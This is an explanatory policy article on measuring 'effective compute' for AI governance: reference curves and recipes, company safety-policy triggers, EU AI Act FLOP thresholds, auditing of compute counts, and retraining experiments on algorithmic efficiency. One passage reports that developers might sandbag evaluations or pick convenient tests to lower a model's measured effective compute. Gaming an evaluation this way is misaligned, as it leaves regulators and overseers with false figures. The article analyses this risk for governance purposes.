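# Public reference models and test sets for measuring effective compute

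## Effective compute and why it needs a public reference

Effective compute measures the computation behind an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. It builds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP, an amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor, at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and more in practice, because real runs do not keep their chips at rated speed.

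Developers and regulators care about training compute because, for a fixed training method, it predicts a model's quality. The simplest measure of quality is loss, the average error a language model makes when it predicts text; lower is better. In repeated experiments, loss has fallen along a smooth curve as training compute increased, a pattern called a scaling law. But each scaling law holds for only one training method. Methods change as researchers find network designs and training algorithms that get better results from the same compute, and as developers improve their choice of data. Two companies can therefore each use 10^24 FLOP and end up with models of quite different quality, a difference that the raw FLOP count doesn't measure.

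Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match a model's measured performance. Dividing it by the compute the developer used gives the compute multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that the reference method would need ten times as much compute as the developer used.

### From a loss to a number of operations

The conversion needs a reference curve, a measured relation between training compute and performance for one fixed training method. To draw one, a laboratory trains a series of models by that method with more and more compute, measures the loss of each on the same text and fits a smooth line through the points. Write L_ref(C) for the loss that the reference method reaches with training compute C. Since the curve only ever falls, each loss on it belongs to exactly one amount of compute, and one can read it backwards. For a model with training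 compute C and loss L:

Effective compute: E = L_ref^(−1)(L)

Compute multiplier: E / C

C does not appear in the first line, so an outsider who has the curve and the loss can calculate a model's effective compute without knowing how much compute the developer used. That amount is needed only to calculate the multiplier.

Here is a worked case, with invented numbers. Suppose the reference curve is

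L_ref(C) = 1.8 + 2.0 × (C / 10^21)^(−0.1)

The 1.8 is a floor, the loss that remains however much compute one adds. The other term shrinks by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. With 10^24 FLOP, the reference method reaches a loss of about 2.802. A developer using the same compute with a better method reaches 2.596. Subtracting the floor from 2.596 leaves 0.796, dividing by 2.0 gives 0.398, and raising that to the power −10 gives about 10^4. Multiplying by 10^21 gives an effective compute of about 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 times the compute the developer used, so the multiplier is 10.

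The exponent of −10 makes the conversion sensitive to small errors. If the developer has mismeasured the loss by 0.01, the effective compute changes by about 13%. The floor causes a worse problem. A model with a loss of 1.79 has no effective compute on this curve, because the reference method would never reach that loss. Well before the loss gets that low, the curve extends beyond the range where anyone has measured it. The answer of 10^25 FLOP in the example is a claim about how an outdated method would perform with ten times the developer's compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, at a price per chip-hour that they call rather optimistic, and probably nobody would spend that on a method no longer in use. So the person doing the conversion usually has to extrapolate from smaller runs.

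### The choices inside the number

The multiplier of 10 holds for one reference method, one body of test text and one time of testing. Changing any of these changes the multiplier, even if the model stays the same.

The multiplier depends on the reference method. If the reference is a somewhat newer method, whose curve has 1.7 where the old one had 2.0, the same model with the same loss has an effective compute of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and a multiplier of 2. One developer could report a multiplier of 10 and another a multiplier of 2 for identical models, and both would be correct.

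The test data matter as much. Testing on computer code instead of prose gives the reference method a different curve, say 1.2 + 1.6 × (C / 10^21)^(−0.1), and the developer's model a different loss, say 1.92. The multiplier is then about 3. A developer who trained mostly on prose would naturally prefer the test on prose. The choice of metric can matter even more than the choice of text. A blog essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, contrasts the error of language models on standard texts, which fell fairly steadily over the years, with the length of text they could take in at once, which grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply. The two metrics therefore give very different histories of progress.

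The same essay points out that the result can depend on which method one rescales. The definition of effective compute scales the old method up until it matches the new model. One could instead scale the new method down until it is only as good as the old one was at 10^24 FLOP, and measure the compute saved. If the two curves have the same shape, the answers agree. But suppose the new method's curve falls a little faster, with an exponent of −0.12 instead of −0.1, and still passes through 2.596 at 10^24 FLOP. Then scaling the new method down gives a saving of about 7 times, while scaling the old method up gives a multiplier of 10. People often treat the two figures as the same, and according to the essay there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

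Estimates of effective compute also depend on when the developer tests the model. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text (pre-training), then improves it with techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Heim and Koessler, drawing on earlier studies, report that these later improvements can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They also report that, for models up to mid-2024, fine-tuning usually used around 1% of the pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Estimates for the same model could therefore differ by an order of magnitude if one developer tests at the end of pre-training and another on the day of release.

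Even the divisor, C, is open to interpretation, since Heim and Koessler found no standardised method for counting training compute. They would count only pre-training, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

### Who fixes these choices today

So far each developer has settled them in private. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company to safety checks, defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as a performance gain equal to scaling up "the baseline model's training compute" by K, but did not name the baseline model. Anthropic planned to measure the gain during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science. The policy did not give the weights, and it described the whole matter as an open research question. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024)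 described effective compute as a measure that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute, but gave no scaling curve.

Companies' safety policies relied on these private figures. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities once a model showed a fourfold rise in effective compute over the last model so assessed. Anthropic would also pause a training run if the new model reached the same effective compute (1x) as a model that required stricter security than the company had in place. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether Anthropic's fourfold rise was a larger or smaller step than Google's sixfold one. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 OpenAI policy as another that used effective compute. To account for gains from fine-tuning, both Anthropic and Google used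 fixed time intervals instead, six months at Anthropic and three at Google. Anthropic explained that it did not yet have a metric for these gains.

Both companies have since dropped the effective-compute trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, commits the company to reporting on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses when the company judges a model significantly more capable. The policy still mentions effective compute in its change log. A footnote also multiplies a threefold growth in compute by a threefold gain in efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup", but only to illustrate what doubling the pace of progress would mean, and it gives no reference method. By *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind had replaced the sixfold interval with an intention to evaluate models "regularly". Under Google's *Frontier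 Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company decides whether an updated model needs a fresh assessment from its provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks.

Effective compute has not necessarily failed as a measure. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that it might replace the concept with something similar. It had also admitted in October 2024 that it could not use its techniques to predict confidently how much more scaling would bring a model to a danger level, which is a related problem. As of October 2026, though, neither company uses a multiple of effective compute as its trigger for testing, and outsiders can check less than they could a year ago.

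Lawmakers have written the main legal thresholds in raw FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The invented model from the worked case used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, but its loss matches what the reference method would reach with 10^25. This gap makes effective compute attractive to regulators, but Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation for now, largely because outsiders could not measure or verify it well.

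### Four things that could be public

To make such a figure checkable, someone could publish a reference curve, a test set, a recipe, a reference model, or some combination of these.

The curve is the easiest to publish, since it consists of a formula and the range of compute over which somebody measured it. With it, an outsider can redo the conversion from a loss of 2.596 to an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP and see whether the developer extrapolated and how far. The outsider still has to trust the developer's report of the loss, and also the curve until someone else can reproduce it.

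To check the loss, an outsider needs the same held-out test set, meaning data that developers have kept out of training, and must be able to run the model on it. Access through a chat window is not enough, because computing the loss requires the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text, which commercial services often do not reveal. Testers must also measure the loss per character or per byte, because models split text into pieces of different lengths and averages per piece are not comparable. If the test set is public, later developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Keeping it secret requires a custodian who runs the tests for everybody and whom outsiders have to trust.

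A reference recipe is the published code, data and settings that others can use to reproduce the reference curve. With it, a university group could retrain the smaller models on the curve and check the published losses. A better-funded body could extend the curve to larger models, replacing extrapolation with measurement. The recipe also helps when the test set has to change, because the formula of the old curve doesn't give losses on new text. If the old text has leaked, or the best models have come too close to the floor, the keeper of the reference can retrain the models by the same recipe (or reuse them, if somebody saved them) and measure a new curve on new text.

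A reference model is one named model whose score sets the level against which testers judge others. An outsider can run it and a newer model on the same test and see which does better, without retraining either or fitting a curve of loss against compute. That is enough to apply a rule such as "any model at least as good as this one must undergo assessment". It is not enough to calculate a compute multiplier, because a single model gives only one point on the curve. Suppose the reference model used 10^24 FLOP and reached a loss of 2.802, and the newer one reaches 2.596. If loss above the floor of 1.8 falls with an exponent of −0.1, the newer model is worth ten times the compute of the reference. With an exponent of −0.2, it is worth about three times as much. In practice, the exponent has to come from a curve. If the reference model runs only on its owner's servers and nobody has published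 its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the owner can alter or retire it, and testers then lose the reference level.

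## Arguments for and against a standard public measure

A legal threshold set in raw FLOP becomes less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. A regulator could lower the threshold to compensate if it knew the rate of improvement. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3 to 60 times a year. After two years at the lower rate, a developer would need about 10^24 FLOP to get the performance that once took 10^25. At the higher rate, it would need about 3 × 10^21.

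Some of that spread probably comes from the choice of reference. In image recognition, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, estimates of how quickly the required compute halves can differ tenfold depending only on which level of performance is held fixed. The main attraction of a standard measure is that if everybody used the same curve and the same test, any remaining disagreements would at least be about AI rather than definitions.

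### Heim and Koessler's assessment

Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute after judging it on the same six criteria by which they had found raw training compute the most suitable metric available.

The first was how well it tracks risk. They reasoned that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance metric behind it. If that metric is a capability test, effective compute is as good as the test. If it is loss, effective compute is about as good as raw training compute. The point about loss seems too harsh, because on the earlier invented curve two models with the same training compute could differ tenfold in effective compute. The paper's own summary also lists effective compute among the better proxies for risk. Their other warning is more persuasive. A number that combines compute and capability looks comprehensive, so regulators who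 rely on it may underestimate the need for a proper risk assessment.

They also found effective compute hard to measure. They could cite only four papers on algorithmic efficiency, and researchers had not agreed on which performance metric to use or when to apply it. Loss improves smoothly with compute but is a poor measure of what a model can do for its users. Capability tests are closer to real use, but scores on them can jump suddenly. Models also often score higher if the prompt includes worked examples or asks them to reason step by step. A published standard could fix all of these choices, which would make the figures comparable but would not make them a good guide to risk.

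Heim and Koessler considered raw compute fairly robust to circumvention, because a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a worse model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, lists four ways around a raw compute measure, drawn from earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers. Effective compute would catch the first three, because testers measure it from the finished model's performance. It would catch the fourth only if testers let the model use as much compute per answer as its users could.

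But a measure that depends on a score gives developers a reason to get a worse score. Heim and Koessler mention that companies might choose convenient tests or sandbag (deliberately underperform). They consider loss harder to manipulate than benchmark scores, but the manipulation needn't be large. On the invented curve, a developer could halve a model's measured effective compute by getting testers to record a loss of 2.653 instead of 2.596, an increase of about 2%.

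A plainer disadvantage is that effective compute can be measured only once a model is trained, whereas developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues argue in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a provider learns this when it commits its chips, shortly before pre-training. At that point it could only forecast the model's loss from smaller runs.

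Heim and Koessler also thought outsiders would struggle to verify effective compute, because they might need more proprietary information than for raw compute. This problem applies mainly to the compute multiplier, since measuring effective compute itself requires no records of the training run. However, anyone who knows both a model's raw compute and its effective compute can learn how efficient the developer's methods are. Heim and Koessler feared that revealing this would intensify competition between companies.

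Their last criterion was whether the metric tracks cost, so that regulation falls on developers who can afford it. Effective compute meets this criterion less well than they judged. They reasoned that most gains in performance come from more compute, but the invented developer with a multiplier of 10 used only 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $0.7 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume. A threshold in effective compute would treat it like a developer who had spent $7 million. This gap grows with the developer's efficiency. Heim and Koessler note that lowering a raw threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress has the same drawback, because it brings startups and academics under rules meant for large companies.

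Despite these problems, they wrote that with more research a standard measure could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, for example through a basket of benchmarks. The comparison is apt because GDP also depends on conventions about what to count, which statistical offices maintain and revise. They thought that until such a standard existed, effective compute was suited to internal use by companies, which have the models and expertise.

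Heim's later work doesn't suggest that he changed his mind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, treats a raw compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues discuss training cost and benchmark scores as alternatives to raw compute, but not effective compute. Other writers have adopted the term "effective compute" without solving the problems of measuring it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites it in one sentence as the way to measure efficiency gains. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a metric that also includes inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers, which would give testers one more quantity to measure.

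Erben and colleagues offer the most useful response. They point out that efficiency experiments at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive, and ask regulators whether the enforcement authorities could pay for targeted ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its improvements to see how much that improvement contributed. An authority that did this regularly and published the code would be well on the way to creating a reference recipe.

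### What must hold for one number to work

A training method has a single compute multiplier only if the ratio of the reference method's compute to its own is the same at every level of performance. People often speak as if this were so, calling a method "ten times as efficient" whatever the size of the model.

The invented method with the slightly steeper curve, whose exponent is −0.12 instead of −0.1, breaks this condition. Its multiplier is 4 at 10^22 FLOP, 10 at 10^24 and 25 at 10^26. A regulator who tested the method only on cheap runs at 10^22 FLOP would conclude that it was four times as efficient as the reference, and would underestimate the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run about sixfold. Experiments described in the next section suggest that some real improvements do depend on scale.

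*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes a fix that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tried. They fitted a statistical model to many results at once, which in effect averages over the different levels of performance. This gives a single rate of progress, but it needs a lot of good data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

Assuming a constant ratio across scales matters less for measuring effective compute itself. If the reference curve extends far enough, a finished model's loss corresponds to one amount of reference compute, so a public body could publish that model's effective compute without that assumption. But it couldn't safely use the resulting multiplier to predict the effective compute of the next, larger model.

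A separate difficulty is that small errors in measured loss cause large errors in effective compute. Suppose testers measure the invented model's loss as 2.616 when it is really 2.596. The error of 0.02 is less than 1% of the loss, but it cuts the effective compute from 10^25 to about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a drop of 22%. If the legal threshold were 10^25 effective FLOP, the model would wrongly fall below it. The same error has a larger effect for better models, because the curve flattens towards its floor and a given change in loss corresponds to a larger change in compute. For a model with an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, it would remove about a third. Errors of this size would matter little to a regulator who only wanted to know the order of magnitude of a model's effective compute, but they would matter a good deal to a developer close to the threshold.

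The test also has to rank models in the same order as other sensible tests would. If one model is better at prose and another at code, a more precise measurement won't settle which has the higher effective compute. Erben and colleagues report that training compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. A basket of benchmarks, which a 2025 study for the Commission worked out in detail, reduces dependence on any one test, but someone still has to choose the tests and their weights.

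The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds to the standard units that the French state imposed after the Revolution to help officials manage a confusing variety of local practices. One of those units, the kilogram, worked because any two accurate scales agree on which of two sacks is heavier, but benchmarks sometimes rank the same two models differently.

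A multiplier is meaningful only if the developer has counted all the compute that went into the model. Leaving some out makes the method look more efficient than it is.

### Checking the FLOP count

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to count training compute. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, usually between 20% and 60% for language models. The parameter-based approach starts from the model:

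C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes in training. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per active parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

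Meta published many of the details for its Llama 3.1 405B model. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more careful calculation that allows for the length of the texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, these chips would need about 134 days at 20% utilisation, 67 days at 40% and 45 days at 60%. An auditor who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run, but not the utilisation, could therefore be unsure of the total by a factor of three.

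Among 23 models with enough published detail for both calculations, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Where researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the difference can reach a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that the regulator use an average. (The body of the study specifies the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but even for figures a factor of 2 apart the two averages differ by only about 6%.)

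The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines but requires less. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider may use either method as long as the result is accurate to within 30% and the provider documents the method. If two estimates differ by a factor of 2, at least one of them falls outside that margin.

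An auditor also needs rules about which operations count. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published a set in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. Under these rules, every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. A chip typically runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format will get the total wrong by a factor of about 2. Developers leave out recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation to save memory, and the compute spent on versions of the model that they later discarded. They may make approximations that change the total by less than 5%. A developer that builds several variants on one base model need report only the one it judges best in a given period, such as six months.

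These rules don't settle whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if other developers could reuse the data. The Commission includes it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, so the model's multiplier would depend noticeably on which definition the auditor applied.

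To confirm a single FLOP figure, an auditor would need the number and type of chips, the numerical format, the running time and the utilisation. To cross-check it, they would also need the active parameters and the token count, which developers tend to guard more closely. The developer supplies all of this information, so it could make the two calculations agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but they admit that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reports.

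Records from cloud companies are more independent, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a training run and are less useful when the developer owns the cloud. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's powers are weaker there. In the jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares, regulators rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

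Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators infer compute from performance and investigate any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reported. This check can find suspicious cases, but it cannot confirm a multiplier. Suppose a developer reports 10^25 FLOP and the model performs as well as the reference method would with 3 × 10^25. The developer may have a method three times as efficient as the reference, or may have reported only a third of the compute it used. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the auditor still has to check the records.

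### Training pipelines too varied for one metric

In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter question whether any single compute metric can still work. They say that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers have since put more compute into later stages, where each FLOP can improve performance far more.

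Their main example is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The writers' best guess is that OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training that used less than 10% extra compute, and by letting the model think for longer when answering. They believe spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

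Other techniques use compute from outside the model's own training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Counting only the student's training, and ignoring the small loss in capability, makes the method seem about 33 times as efficient as the teacher's. Adding the compute used to train the teacher lowers the multiplier to slightly below 1. It is not obvious which count is right, since a developer may use one teacher to train many students. Developers also train reward models, which only score another model's answers during training, and current rules ignore that compute.

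This makes the multiplier hard to calculate, because nobody knows what to divide by. Effective compute is less affected, since testers derive it from performance and don't need to know which stage of training produced the gain. But the test has to detect the gain. Reasoning training does not aim to make a model better at predicting ordinary text, so a measure based on loss could miss most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-high. If testers used GPQA Diamond instead, they might find that a reference method without reasoning training would need an implausibly large amount of compute to score 77%, or would never reach that score. They would also have to decide how long the model may think and whether it may use tools such as web search, which raise performance without additional training.

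In a footnote, the writers concede that if only pre-training efficiency were changing, policymakers could cope by updating their thresholds from time to time. This weakens the case for the simplest public measure, which uses a loss-based curve and a pre-training recipe, because it would correct mainly for the kind of progress that the critics consider manageable. However, regulators would still need some such measure to know how far to move the threshold.

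The article does not recommend giving up on compute. Developers allocate it before training, and auditors can examine it afterwards. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the developers who spend the most. The article suggests research into better compute metrics, a wider set of evaluations alongside them, and possibly regulating applications or whole organisations instead of individual models.

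### Ranking models by raw compute

Erben and colleagues propose a way to avoid the efficiency adjustment. They would use raw compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to track a fixed level of capability. If all developers' methods improve at about the same rate, ranking models by FLOP remains a reasonable guide to which are the most capable. The regulator then needs no reference curve, test set or recipe.

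The threshold in this scheme would normally rise. Training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for a doubling. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they feared that the current one would cover more models than the authorities could assess. However, their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to about 2,000 models above 10^25.

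The threshold could also move automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule under which, for the next three months, extra requirements would apply to any model that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Erben and colleagues mainly object that such a rule may miss gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach similar capabilities with less compute. Developers would also find it harder to plan, and the leading companies could influence the threshold through what they chose to disclose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something closer to an efficiency adjustment, in which regulators would keep a threshold in raw compute but change it whenever a model reached a given performance with less compute than any earlier model. This would require a trusted test and honest FLOP figures, but no reference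 curve.

Ranking by FLOP works well only if leading developers are about equally efficient. The hypothetical developer with a multiplier of 10 and 10^24 FLOP would have a better model than a competitor that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the reference method, but would rank lower. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones through post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

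The choice between ranking and adjusting depends mostly on what a threshold is for. If regulators want to see new capabilities early, the top 10 to 20 models are the ones to examine. If they want to catch every model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, ranking works poorly, because models drop out of the top group as larger ones appear, even though they remain just as capable. Erben and colleagues reply that society may by then have adapted to the older capabilities, and that the AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact justify it. To use that power consistently, though, officials would need to know which small models perform as well as much larger ones, and a public measure of effective compute would help identify them.

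## Experiments that retrain models to a fixed target

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance, train models with an old method and a new one until each reaches it, and compare the compute used. If the target is low enough for both methods to reach with little compute, this gives a compute multiplier without extrapolation. Researchers have run several such experiments, and some published enough code and data to serve as small reference recipes.

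### AlexNet-level image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The AlexNet they trained put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted how many epochs (complete passes through the training pictures) later networks needed to match that score, then multiplied the epochs by the number of training pictures and the operations per picture to get the compute.

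By 2019, the network EfficientNet-b0 could reach the target with a 44th of AlexNet's compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient over the same period. Most of the gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet-b0 needed a 22nd as many epochs but only halved the operations in each. Hernandez and Brown relied on figures from its developers instead of training this last network themselves.

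Hernandez and Brown used public implementations and nearly the same settings for every network, but the result depended on small decisions. The standard settings cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached the target at epoch 31. When they lowered the rate smoothly instead, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although the networks' final accuracy hardly changed. The exact target also mattered. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown recommended that researchers publish whole learning curves so that others could see how much a result depends on the target.

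The rate also varied by task. Matching an early neural translation system took 61 times less compute after three years, a halving every six months. The figure of 44 leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. No earlier method had reached 79.1%, so there was no older training run to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown suggested that such first-time gains might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

Their paper also contains an early estimate of effective compute, relative to the methods of 2012. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times in six years. They called this part of the paper speculative because the 25-fold gain came from image recognition, while the largest runs were mostly for games and language.

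With the paper, OpenAI announced that it would "start tracking efficiency SOTAs (states of the art) publicly". VentureBeat (2020) described the launch as an effort to identify promising methods for scaling up. Anyone could submit a result for image recognition or translation, with the supporting calculation. But the tracker lapsed almost at once. According to a January 2025 index entry, its repository, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), was last changed on 1 June 2020, and the newest result in its tables is from May 2019. One row has an uncorrected error. It lists a tenfold saving for EfficientNet-b1 over ResNet-50, but the compute figures beside it, 17 and 0.75, imply a saving of about 23 times.

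### Retraining a decade of language-model improvements

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

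The experiments started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. All versions trained on C4, a public collection of web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
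|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared their full modern Transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was the dominant kind of language model before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the 5.3 target, while the product of the separate gains predicted 21.7. For four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain 1.33. They suspect that removing one part from a well-adjusted system does more damage than reverting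 all the parts together. The results also depended on the method of comparison. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gain from the four improvements rose from 1.33 to 2.7, and the gain over the LSTM fell from 7.9 to 5.9.

The retraining experiments did not cover three improvements. Published estimates for these were about 2 for networks that activate only some of their parts for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Including them brought the total to about 76, but the earlier estimate of 22,000 was still roughly 290 times larger.

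To look for the rest, they trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted curves of the same form as in the earlier worked example. The loss above a floor of 1.9 scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer, −0.089 for a "retro" Transformer without the four improvements and −0.067 for the LSTM. The relative efficiency of the two Transformers therefore stays nearly constant, but the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. Extrapolating the fits to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gave a factor of 77.

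For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the total gain was a factor of 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better split of compute between model size and data another 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch accounts for 72% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the figure of 22,000, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to data, tokenizers, many small innovations or error in their own exponents.

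Such an error could be large. By the 6 × N × D formula, their biggest Transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is for about 65,000 times more compute than anything they trained. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number at 10^22 FLOP. They also found little literature on how to scale LSTMs, and more careful tuning at each size might narrow the gap.

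### What this means for a curve measured cheaply

Gundlach and colleagues published their code, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a 2017 Nvidia chip. A public body could easily do the same, but it is unclear how far anyone could trust the result at the scale of commercial models.

An error in the exponent causes a larger error in the compute estimate the further the curve is extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues cite another group's measurements of the exponent for Transformers, which range from 0.092 to 0.106. Suppose a reference curve has an exponent of 0.093, its largest measured run used 10^17 FLOP, and a new model's loss corresponds to 10^25 FLOP on the curve. If the true exponent is 0.106, the correct answer is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much. If the largest measured run had used 10^23 FLOP, the correct answer would be 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate would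 be off by less than a factor of 2.

A reference recipe must also specify how model size grows with compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow roughly together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Assuming the second rule is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the first one wastes. The factor is only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, so the older rule would have passed a small-scale test, but the factor reaches 7 at 10^23 and 46 at 10^25. If a regulator had built the older rule into a reference recipe, any developer who merely followed the 2022 advice would have been credited with a multiplier that grew with model size.

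The choice of reference can determine whether a measurement shows any algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token, all trained by the same method. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year against an LSTM reference but stays at 2 against an ordinary Transformer. The LSTM trend comes entirely from larger budgets, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as a sign of improving methods.

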